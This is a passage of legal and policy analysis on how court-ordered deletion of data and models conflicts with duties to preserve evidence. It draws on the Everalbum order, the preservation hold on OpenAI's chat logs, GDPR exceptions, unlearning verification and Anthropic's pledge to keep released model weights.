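A duty to delete can conflict with a duty to keep evidence. Everalbum's order let the company keep material that a government agency had requested or that the law required it to keep, including under rules on preserving evidence for a lawsuit. The company had to describe what it was keeping and identify the legal duty. Once that duty ended, it had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had destroyed the material.

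OpenAI faced a much broader hold in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. It normally removes chats from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes them. In May 2025 a judge ordered it to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users believed they had erased, because the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside.

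The order also shows a mismatch between American and European law. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. To justify keeping a European user's deleted chats, a company would probably have to rely on the separate exception for legal claims.

Checking a deletion can create a similar conflict. Zhou and colleagues' method for verifying unlearning requires the original model and the records that the provider was supposed to remove. If a company destroys both within 90 days, the check becomes impossible. To use the method, a regulator would have to delay the final destruction or give the material to an independent custodian, who would then hold another copy.

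Some developers also choose to keep models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests. Under this policy, retiring a model ends its public use but does not delete its weights. If Anthropic retrained a model to remove a person's data, the promise would be a reason to keep the earlier version, which still contained that data.

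An order like the one against Everalbum would override that promise, because the order exempts from deletion only material that an agency has requested or that the law requires a company to keep.
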